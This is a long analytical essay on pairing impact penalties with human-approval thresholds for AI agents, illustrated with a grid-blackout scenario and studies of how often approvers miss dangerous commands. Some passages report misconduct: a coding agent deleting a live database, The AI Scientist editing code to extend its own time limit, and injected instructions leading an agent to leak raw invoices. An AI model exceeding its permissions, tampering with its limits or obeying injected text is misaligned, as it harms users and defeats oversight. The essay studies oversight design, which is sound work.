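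Wang and colleagues describe a research system called ACE that asks for one decision on an abstract plan, and a coding agent called Devin that asks for approval of its plan and again when it submits the finished code. The approver sees less detail but is interrupted less often. On the grid, however, plans go out of date. A plan approved at 15:30 on August 14 would have depended on lines that were no longer working at 16:00, so the agent would need a rule for how far it could depart from the plan before asking again.

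It is probably most practical to score plans where they exist and keep a running total of impact for everything else. Software engineers already use crude running totals. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends nested limits, including caps on spending and on how often an agent can call outside services, because some actions that are safe individually are dangerous together. A spending cap limits the total across many actions, although it measures money rather than impact.

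### Who computes the score

In the simplest hybrid, the agent scores the impact of its own actions. A low score lets it avoid both the penalty and the wait for human approval, so an agent that can influence its scoring has two reasons to score its actions low.

Wang and colleagues rank ways of enforcing a rule by reliability. A written instruction to the model is the least reliable, because text on a malicious web page can cause the model to ignore it. A second model that checks the first is somewhat more reliable, but an attacker may be able to fool it in the same way. Separate programs that apply fixed rules are more reliable than either, and blocks built into the operating system are more reliable still.

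A fixed program can check a command's contents more easily than it can predict the command's effects. Grid engineers have simulators that predict how power will flow after a switching operation, so a simulator outside the agent's control could compute the score. Nobody has an equivalent for email, where the impact of a message depends on who reads it and what they do next.

The designer also has to decide whether the same measure should set both the penalty and the threshold. Using one measure is simpler, but a single error then disables both controls. Some actions, such as load shedding on August 14, call for a low penalty but a high score against the approval threshold. Using what a competent operator would do as the baseline rightly removes the penalty for such an action, but it also removes the request for human approval.

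Using two separate measures fixes this. The penalty can keep that baseline, while the threshold counts the megawatts that a command disconnects. Shedding 1,500 megawatts then scores about zero on the first measure and 1,500 on the second, so the penalty doesn't discourage the agent from doing it, but the agent still has to ask for approval. However, somebody has to write down what a competent operator would do in every situation the agent might meet, and nobody has done this for most jobs.

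### The penalty after approval

Designers who lack such a baseline have to compare actions with doing nothing, and then an operator's approval isn't enough to get the agent to act. In the previous section's grid example, cutting 1,500 megawatts in time has an impact score of 60,300 because it saves customers from the blackout. With λ at 1 and a reward of 603 points, the agent would lose 59,697 points by making the cut its operator had just approved.

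The designer can keep the penalty despite the operator's approval, waive it for the approved effects, or move the baseline to the approved state. The table shows each rule's penalty, in points, if the agent cuts the approved 1,500 megawatts and if it cuts 2,000 instead.

| Rule after approval | Penalty for cutting 1,500 MW | Penalty for cutting 2,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the penalty | 60,300 | 59,800 |
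| Waive it for approved effects | 0 | 0 |
| Move the baseline | 0 | 500 |

Keeping the penalty means that an action must earn more than its penalty before the agent will ask for approval. That can be useful for medium-sized actions. If a maintenance outage affects 150 megawatts and earns 200 points, the agent still gains 50 points and will ask. If the outage earns only 100, the agent won't bother the operator with it. But the rule stops the agent from asking about the rescue at all. It also perversely favors cutting more power, because each extra megawatt the agent cuts makes the outcome a little more like the blackout and lowers the penalty by a point.

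Waiving the penalty for approved effects removes the obstacle only if the operator approves the right effects. The request has to name what the power cut will prevent, and the waiver has to cover it. If the request is only "May I cut 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron?", a waiver for that cut would not reduce the penalty, because those customers lose power in the baseline too. The penalty comes from the 60,300 megawatts that stay on.

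Even then, the agent incurs no penalty for cutting too much, because the extra 500 megawatts would have lost power in the blackout anyway. A separate program would have to reject any command that exceeds the approved amount. The waiver works better on an ordinary day. If the operator approves a 150-megawatt maintenance outage and the agent cuts 200, the penalty still applies to the other 50.

A waiver also needs an impact measure that can be divided into separate effects. Impact measured in megawatts is easy to divide by place. Attainable utility preservation is harder to divide because it adds up changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of goals, combining all of an action's effects into one score. A designer would struggle to work out how much of that score came from the effects on Cleveland.

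Moving the baseline means that the agent's actions are compared with the world the operator agreed to, in which Cleveland and Akron are dark and everyone else has power. The agent then has a reason to do exactly what it proposed. It loses 500 points if it cuts 2,000 megawatts and 60,300 if it fails to act. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets an approver edit a proposed action as well as accept or reject it, which would fit the rule well. An operator could change 1,500 megawatts to 1,200, and the new figure would become the baseline, provided that 1,200 was enough to save the grid.

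The moved baseline can reward the agent for undoing changes that others make after the approval. Suppose an operator restores 20 megawatts to a hospital district by hand. The world now differs from the approved state by 20 megawatts, and the agent can lower its penalty by cutting that power again. The starting-state baseline has the same interference problem. This suggests that an approved state should expire within minutes or be updated as operators act.

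Under a stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the rescue at most once. Under the original inaction baseline, the penalty for keeping 60,300 megawatts of customer load connected would return as soon as a waiver expired, giving the agent a reason to switch those customers off. The waiver would therefore have to be permanent.

Reconnecting Cleveland changes the supply to customers who draw 1,500 megawatts, so it also scores far above τ. A sensible request would ask for permission both to cut the power and to restore it, so that the city isn't left without power while the agent waits for a second approval.

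### When no answer comes

When a power grid is failing, the operator may have only minutes or seconds to answer a request for approval. The agent therefore needs instructions for what to do if no answer comes.

If an unanswered approval request counts as refusal, the grid fails while the agent waits. That rule would be right for an agent that books flights, because a missed booking is a small loss. If silence counts as consent, the approval requirement only delays the action briefly, and actions are most likely to go ahead unreviewed when the control room is too busy to reply, which is also when a bad proposal would do the most damage. Passing the request to a second person helps only if there is time to reach one.

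*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* works through a case with a similar deadline, in which an agent must handle alerts in a telephone company's control center within five minutes. The agent fixes problems in the two lowest priority classes by itself but must hand those in the two highest to a person. The most serious alerts therefore take the slowest route but still have to meet the five-minute limit.

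The remaining option is for people to give permission in advance. Automatic load shedding, which FirstEnergy lacked, is an old example of this standing authorization. Engineers decide ahead of time which customers lose power and under what conditions, and equipment carries out the decision in seconds without further approval.

Its main drawback is that the approver decides without seeing the situation. A faulty sensor might report a collapse that isn't happening, and 1,500 megawatts of customers would lose power unnecessarily. That risk seems acceptable on the figures from 2003. Each blackout the rule prevented would save 60,300 megawatts, so by megawatts alone the rule would break even at about forty false alarms per blackout prevented. The tradeoff is much less favorable when the emergency action is nearly as destructive as the emergency.

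Standing authorization also lets the agent act without asking and, if the waiver applies in advance, without an impact penalty. With both controls off, safety depends on how narrowly people wrote the permission.

Permissions tend to widen over time. Many of the products that Wang and colleagues surveyed have an "always allow" button, which approves every future action of the same kind. Each click adds to what the agent may do, and users rarely take any of it back. Wang and colleagues also describe an incident in July 2025 in which a Replit coding agent deleted a live database during a development task. Someone had set the agent's permissions too broadly, so it could write to the real data.

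A grid operator could avoid much of this by giving brief, conditional permission. At 15:42, when FirstEnergy's staff began to suspect trouble, an agent could have asked for permission to cut 1,500 megawatts if the load on one named line passed a set level within the next half hour. The operator would have had some time to think, and the agent could have acted as soon as the load passed that level. If it never did, the permission would have lapsed at the end of the half hour.

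### Asking what the agent may change

Zhang, Durfee and Singh worked out the human-approval half of the hybrid mathematically in their 2018 paper *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. They replace the impact score with the question of whether the agent has permission to make a change. They describe the world as a set of features, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is open. The agent knows that it may change some features (free) and must not change others (locked). It treats the rest (unknown) as locked until the user says otherwise.

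In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. The quickest route crosses a carpet and would dirty it. Other routes involve moving a box or opening a door. The robot could ask the user about every object in the building, but the paper rejects this as "unbearably tedious". Instead, the robot first discards features that would never affect its choice. For example, it needn't ask about a box if no sensible route would involve moving that box, whatever the user said about the other objects.

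That may still leave too many questions. The paper supposes that the robot can ask once, about at most k features, and has it choose the question with the smallest possible regret:

regret(Q) = max [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

Here Q is the set of features the robot asks about, Q′ is any other set it could have asked about, and C is the set of features the user would let it change. The value u is how well the robot can do once it hears the answer. The maximum runs over every possible Q′ and C, so the regret is the most the robot could lose by asking about Q instead of another set.

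Suppose the robot already has a permitted route that takes 20 steps. A route across the carpet would take 8 steps and one that moves a box would take 12, but the robot can ask about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits and the box was fine. The robot then takes 20 steps when it could have taken 12, a regret of 8. If it asks about the box, the worst case is that the box is off limits and the carpet was fine, a regret of 12. The robot therefore asks about the carpet, which has the smaller worst-case regret, and it can work this out without guessing how likely the user is to say yes.

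Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each. The method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search and took much less time. Its advantage over simpler methods was greatest when there were many relevant carpets and the robot could ask about only a few. A rough version of the method is no less safe for the user, because the robot can still take the permitted route it already had if it asks a poor question.

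The 2018 method assumes that the robot starts with an acceptable plan. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, address the harder case in which it doesn't. The robot asks about one feature at a time and tries to find an acceptable plan, or prove that none exists, in as few questions as possible. Unlike the 2018 method, this one needs estimates of how likely the user is to agree.

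One of their examples has two routes. Both change feature 1, but the upper route also changes feature 2 and the lower route also changes feature 3. The user will permit a change to feature 1 with probability 0.5, and to each of the others with probability 0.6.

It is better for the robot to ask about feature 1 first, because a no rules out both routes at once. Half the time it stops after that question. Otherwise it asks about feature 2, and in 40 percent of those cases it must also ask about feature 3. The average is 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7 questions, compared with 2.24 if it starts with feature 2, the likeliest yes.

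Finding the best order for the questions gets slow as the number of features grows. With 14 carpets, the exact method took about 41 seconds to choose each question. The paper's faster approximations asked almost as few questions. A grid agent with a few minutes left should start with whatever every workable plan depends on. If every such plan involves cutting power to Cleveland, the agent should ask about that first rather than take up the operator's time with the details of any one plan.

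Unlike a hybrid, these methods ignore the size of a change. They forbid even a small change to a locked feature, however much good it would do, and allow any change to a free one. Zhang and colleagues put no penalty on changes that the user has permitted. If an operator allowed the agent to change Cleveland's power supply, the agent could cut off the city to slightly reduce wear on a transformer. A hybrid could use the method for choosing questions and still penalize the changes that the answers allow.

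### Ranking deference above low impact

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines deference to humans and low impact in one objective. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. The paper studies this objective in an off-switch game, where an assistant can act at once, wait for a human to allow or refuse the action, or switch itself off.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms:

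U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

- U₁ is deference. It is +1 if the agent waits for the human and −1 if it acts without waiting or switches itself off.
- U₂ protects the off-switch. It falls below zero if the agent changes the chance that the switch will work.
- U₃ is truthfulness. It is +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
- U₄ is low impact. It is a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that can't see the whole state of the world, and it runs from 0 for no impact down to −1.
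- U₅ is the ordinary task reward, which has to stay between −B and B.

The weights fall in order from α₁ to α₅, all of them positive, and they have to satisfy three further conditions:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅

In the last condition, |c| is in effect the smallest impact that the agent must never trade for task reward.

Suppose B is 1, |c| is 0.1 and the weights are 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1. By waiting instead of acting, the agent gains 2 × 34 = 68 points on the first term. Waiting leaves the off-switch alone, so acting gains nothing on the second term. Even if the agent would lie while waiting and tell the truth while acting, acting could gain at most 44 points on truthfulness, 21 through lower impact and 2 through the task. That totals 67, so waiting always scores higher. Similarly, an impact of 0.1 loses 2.1 points, which is more than the 2 points the task can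 add.

The paper's first theorem covers a single round of the game. If the weights satisfy these conditions, then under every best strategy the agent waits for the human whenever it can, leaves the off-switch alone, tells the truth and keeps its impact as low as possible. It pursues the task only after meeting these priorities. The result holds even if the human makes mistakes, because it depends only on the agent's own weights.

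Real agents would learn the five terms imperfectly. Nayebi shows that the chance of a failure is then at most a constant times the size of the errors, and that the constant shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. The weights in the example barely meet the conditions and give a constant of about 11. An error of 0.01 would then allow a failure rate of up to about 11 percent, so a designer would want much wider gaps. A further theorem extends the results to many rounds and to agents that create copies of themselves.

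The design differs from a hybrid in two important ways. It has no threshold, so the agent asks before every action, which would overwhelm any operator on a grid. It also still applies the impact term after the human says yes. This is an extreme form of the rule of keeping the penalty, because low impact always outranks the task. A grid agent built this way wouldn't propose cutting off Cleveland if any lower-impact proposal was available, even if the cut was the only way to save the grid.

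A February 2026 version suggests a variant that ignores impact up to a level τ and penalizes only the excess. This is nearly the reverse of a hybrid, where the penalty governs the small effects. The same version also switches to the stepwise inaction baseline. In the 2025 version, the agent compared the world after its action with the world as it stood before, so changes that other people made could count against it.

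Nayebi also describes a running total called a "control meter", which starts near 0 and goes up to 1. Each action raises it by an amount the designer sets according to the action's risk, plus a little random noise. If a routine switching operation added 0.01, fifty of them would raise the meter to about 0.5. Nayebi uses the meter only to prove that people are unlikely to lose control gradually, and the agent never receives it as a reward. A hybrid could keep the same running total and have the agent ask for approval when it passes a set level.

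Nayebi proves that an agent can accept every correction and still do more harm than good. Guaranteeing a benefit takes two more assumptions. The first is vigilance, which means that the human refuses whenever letting the agent act looks worse than stopping it, given the available information. If the approver says yes to everything, the agent will still wait for approval, but the guarantee no longer applies. How closely real approvers meet the vigilance assumption is an empirical question.

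The second assumption is that shutting the agent down at the start is, on average, no worse than neutral. This is reasonable for a cleaning robot, but it would fail for a grid agent that people used only in emergencies, since switching it off would cause a blackout.

### Permission tiers in current products

Agents on the market in 2026 sort their actions into tiers that look much like a hybrid's threshold. Wang and colleagues found that 15 of the 21 products they surveyed request approval while the agent is running. Sixteen let users limit which files, tools or networks the agent can reach, and 14 let users write rules for it.

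OpenAI's system card for Operator, its web-browsing agent, describes three levels of control. The agent asks for confirmation before any action with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it works only while the user is watching. It also declines some high-risk tasks altogether, which a hybrid with a single threshold cannot do. A grid company might want the same arrangement, since there are probably actions that no operator on duty should be able to approve alone.

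Claude Code by default shows the user each command before running it, and it checks commands against a blocklist. It can also run in a sandbox, where it works without asking for approval. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut prompts by 84 percent. Cursor, another coding tool, lets administrators choose whether to allow an action, warn about it, require an extra approval step or deny it. GitHub's Copilot CLI has a "YOLO" mode that skips approval.

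The research system RTBAS is the closest match to a hybrid's threshold. It estimates the risk of each action and requests approval only for the risky ones. In its developers' tests, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2 percent. None of the 21 products had adopted it, although Codex does something similar by requesting approval only when an action would go outside its sandbox.

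All of these resemble the hybrid only loosely, because they filter actions from outside the agent. A rule or a classifier decides whether an action can run, but the tiers don't make the agent prefer the smaller of two permitted actions. A coding agent with permission to edit a project could fix a bug by changing one line or by rewriting twenty files, and the gate would allow both. An impact penalty would give the agent a reason to change the one line.

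## What human approvers catch and miss

Once an action's score passes τ, a hybrid relies on a person to notice any problem with it. How well people do this depends on what the request shows them, how much of it they understand, how long they spend on it, and what their approval triggers.

### The request and the answer

Most agents now on the market ask for approval in a single line. Wang and colleagues found that production prompts mostly show a raw command, and that ChatGPT Actions and Manus by default give no context when they ask whether to allow an action. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that when a person approves each important action by a bank's agent, they should see the specific resource it will affect. Under the same rule, a grid operator would see which districts are about to lose power instead of the number of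 a circuit breaker.

The approver also has to understand what is on the screen. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology lab to list what an overseer needs: knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and a chance to step in before a failure becomes serious. They argue that builders concentrate on the last of these by adding pause buttons and approval prompts, which are little help to someone who can't tell when to use them. In a 2022 review cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers, and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies require.

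People don't spend long on each request. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve each of a simulated assistant's 18 actions spent an average of 142 seconds on the whole set, or about eight seconds per action. That may be enough time to judge an airport taxi booking, but it is far too little for a power cut.

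An approval can also authorize more than the approver saw. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that approving the command "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code the script contains. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* approved an action, and the agent did something the developer didn't expect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends tracing an approved action through to its effects, to check that a refusal blocks every route and that a changed action needs a new approval. Its author's own approval queue failed this audit.

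An approver may let a harmful action through because they didn't read the request, didn't understand what the action would do, or understood it and judged wrongly. These failures need different remedies. Sending fewer requests might help an approver who has stopped reading them, but not one who reads a command carefully and still can't tell what it does.

### Approving without reading

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, fewer than half of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read agents' requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people were reporting on themselves.

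The most direct evidence appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026). When Wang and colleagues surveyed Claude Code in April, it asked users to approve commands by default. Since August 14, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used auto mode, in which a classifier model, rather than the user, judges whether each action is acceptable or risky. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

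A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

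Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused just 6 that the classifier allowed. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

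The experiment has several weaknesses, though its result would have to be wrong by a wide margin to be reassuring. The testers were not looking after their own projects, so the dangerous command threatened nothing they cared about. Each of them saw only one such command, so the experiment can't show whether catching one would have made them more alert to the next. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the drop from 17 to 5 percent may be because fast clickers were more likely to get that far. Anthropic was also studying its own product while announcing that it would become the default. The article doesn't give the number of harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, which makes its catch rate hard to judge, since a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands.

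Anthropic's usage data point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless, and even a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent if 3 requests in 100 were bad. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more informative because they are evidently reading some requests. But people reject plans for many reasons, including a preference for building the feature another way, so the 39 percent is better evidence of engagement than of an ability to spot danger.

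Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had at some point turned off some or all approval requests, either by bypassing permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because the two groups may have involved different kinds of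 work. For example, people might approve actions by hand because the work is risky. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from users and researchers, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw with no demonstrated damage. The approval step contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to act without asking, accepting the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

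These counts show that there is often no approver at all, so a designer who relies on someone reviewing every request above τ has to allow for users who get tired of the requests and switch them off. The counts don't measure how often approvers fail, because people post about a drive that an agent wiped but seldom about a bad command they refused.

### Reading without understanding

In 31 of the 290 reports, the approval prompt didn't show the user enough to make a decision. Six of those 31 also involved automatic approval. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The user only needed to know that this word would change, but the prompt contained a dense shell script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the change and then searched for the result. The prompt also included an option to skip approval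 for that editing command in future.

Human approvers can miss a threat when a command's wording is familiar. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analyzed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players missed about a third of the threats overall, but only 11.7 percent of blatantly destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk. The command they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which 64.7 percent approved. It sounds like a routine check, but it runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, and in the game the script sent data to an outside server. The script was visible in a log just above the prompt, so some players hadn't read it and others had presumably read it without understanding it.

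The players did far better than Anthropic's testers, but they knew the game was testing them, and about a third of the commands they saw were threats. Few people could stay that suspicious through a working day when nearly every command is harmless.

An approver can fully understand a request and still miss a problem that lies in something the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Malicious instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary. As with the 30 small power cuts in the previous section, the harm is visible only when someone looks at the steps together.

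Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better request would help. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, showed each group a different screen, and had each person decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
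| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the uncertainty range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, stating the consequence made no difference, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. The approver also relies on a program to work out the consequence. In a separate test, that program detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations, and an approver would see no warning about the rest.

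A clearer display can also raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave 12 people a redesigned record of what an agent had done and assumed. They found errors faster than with the old display but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants in these studies often defended a wrong answer by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process.

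### Understanding and still saying yes

Yan's experiment comes closest to isolating bad judgment, because every request described the action in plain language and specified the data, recipient or amount of money involved. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The tasks they had set required 11 of its 18 actions, and the other seven went further, including buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was traveling.

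One group reviewed every action and approved 40.3 percent of the seven extra ones. In a second group, a model handled some of the routine actions and passed the rest to the participants, who approved 46.1 percent of the extra actions. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask", and when the assistant asked, they approved 66.8 percent of the extra actions.

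Not all of these approvals were clearly mistakes. Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, but many people would be happy for an assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight, which 88 percent of the first group allowed. Letting the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch is harder to defend, but 12 of the 34 people in that group allowed it.

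Approvers also refuse actions they should allow. In Wauters's game, players blocked a command that clears out old build files 45 percent of the time, probably because it looks much like the one that wipes a disk. That mistake causes only a short delay. But an operator who refused to cut off Cleveland because the request looked dangerous could have caused a far larger blackout, so a hybrid system can't assume that refusing an alarming request is always safe.

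### Losing the skill to judge

So far we have assumed that the approver can judge a request properly with enough time and information. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that working with agents erodes this ability. It builds on a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, who pointed out that automation leaves people with the rare and difficult cases while taking away the practice that would prepare them.

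By one account, people who stop doing a task become worse at recognizing what is normal. They start to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent, and they approve more quickly. Developers may then train the agent on those approvals as if each one indicated good work. The agent learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which leads people to check its work even less carefully.

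A hybrid is especially prone to this problem because it deliberately takes routine work away from people. An operator whose agent had balanced the grid for years might have very little recent experience of moving load when they had to judge a request to black out a city.

Some evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Communications of the ACM describes research published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 on doctors who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous lesions fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who described feeling distant from code that agents had written for them. One had trouble changing even a font size because they first had to work out how the code fitted together.

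Neither finding quite establishes the argument. The doctors became worse at doing a task without help, which is different from judging someone else's proposal, and the developer may have been reading unfamiliar code. The training loop is so far only a prediction. People may also adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine leaves the user to evaluate a page, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan already under way. Anthropic's usage measurements, summarized in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, give slight evidence of adaptation. Experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

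### Asking less often and asking better

Mitchell and colleagues partly share the more hopeful view that approval steps fail largely because of bad design, and much of their paper is a list of repairs. But they think better screens can't make up for an exhausted or unqualified overseer.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and 5 percent later, which suggests that sending fewer requests would help. But even early on, they missed about five in six. In Yan's experiment, participants who wrote rules received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action individually. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment was a poor test of whether reducing fatigue helps.

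A hybrid might improve human review more through the kind of requests it sends than through their number, which depends partly on λ. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among routine ones that looked much the same, whereas a request to disconnect a city would stand out. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6 percent of practitioners said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said the same of unexpected requests. These answers are self-reported, and nobody has yet run Anthropic's experiment with a few large, unusual requests instead of many small ones.

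Preventing bad proposals may also help more than training people to correct them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of supervising agents that operate a computer in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. According to the summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

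Judging by the 39 percent rejection rate, approving whole plans gets people to engage. It works best for catching an agent that has misunderstood the goal. But an agent doesn't always follow its plan, and the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed tended to treat the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single command. Passi and Singh describe a case involving The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An approver who saw only a sensible plan to run the experiments would have had no warning of this. A hybrid could use plan approval to check the overall aim and still require separate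 approval before any irreversible step.

Zhong and colleagues prefer to show people what an agent has done rather than what it proposes to do. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them, so the user can review the real effects of a whole session at once. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary area for the user to reject, but the tests didn't measure whether real users would have done so. The method also requires changes that can be held back until the user approves them, which is possible with an edited file but not with a power cut or a sent email.

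Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, to check whether approvers catch them. An overseer who misses one might get a break, a temporary change of job or more training. Anthropic's experiment in effect gave each of 1,053 people a single canary. A grid company could do the same by occasionally sending its operators an unjustified request to cut off a district, with the command disconnected so that approving it would have no effect.

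Hsu and colleagues say that a bank's claim to have an agent under human approval fails if the logs show "reflexive acceptance", but a log full of approvals could equally mean that the agent proposes sensible things. A log of missed canaries would be much stronger evidence that people are approving requests without checking them properly. Regular canaries might also keep people alert by giving them a reason to expect bad requests, as in the browser game. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without overseeing any better. On the grid, an operator might also mistake a real emergency request for a test.

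### Where people and formulas differ

An impact penalty and a human approver have nearly opposite weaknesses. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant, the penalty would still favor poison over oxygen on the thousandth day. A plant worker who saw the names of the two gases would know at once which one was dangerous, but by the fiftieth request of a shift, the worker might approve the poison without reading its name.

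The errors also need different fixes. When a designer finds that a formula scores poison too low, they can correct it once and the correction applies every time. An approver who misses a command late in the afternoon might have caught it that morning, so there may be no misunderstanding to correct. The fix is to change the approver's working conditions, which helps only as long as the employer maintains the change.

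Anthropic's classifier doesn't tire as a human approver does, but unlike an impact penalty, it assesses whether an action is destructive and whether it matches what the user wanted. Its 89 percent catch rate is therefore not evidence that a penalty would do as well, though it does suggest that another kind of automated control could take over part of the approver's job.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which is roughly the division of labor in a hybrid. This relies on people checking much more carefully when the stakes are high, but 910 of Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

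## How a weak penalty shifts the load onto approvers

Lowering the penalty weight λ makes the agent take larger actions, so more of them cross the approval threshold τ and become requests that somebody has to read. A small model can show how fast these requests accumulate. Its numbers are invented, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the load on any real approver.

### A model of the load

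Suppose an agent can do each task on a small scale or a large one. If the task has value v and the agent accepts an impact of I, it earns v · ln(1 + I), where ln is the natural logarithm. More impact always earns more, but each extra unit earns less than the one before. After subtracting the penalty, the agent maximizes

v · ln(1 + I) − λI

The agent increases its impact until the value of one more unit equals the penalty for it, which happens when v/(1 + I) = λ. It therefore chooses I = v/λ − 1, or does nothing if v is below λ. When τ is 9, it needs approval whenever v is more than 10λ. For example, if v is 2 and λ is 0.3, the agent chooses an impact of about 5.7 and acts without approval. If λ is lowered to 0.1, it chooses an impact of 19 and the task goes to the approver.

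Because most tasks are minor and a few are valuable, the model gives v an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The share of tasks worth more than x is then e⁻ˣ, so out of 1,000 tasks in a day, the agent requests approval for about 1,000 · e^(−10λ).

Suppose also that 2 percent of requests are harmful, and that the approver stops 90 percent of the harmful ones among the day's first 50 requests but only 10 percent of those that come later.

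| λ | Requests per 1,000 tasks | Harmful requests | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 135 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
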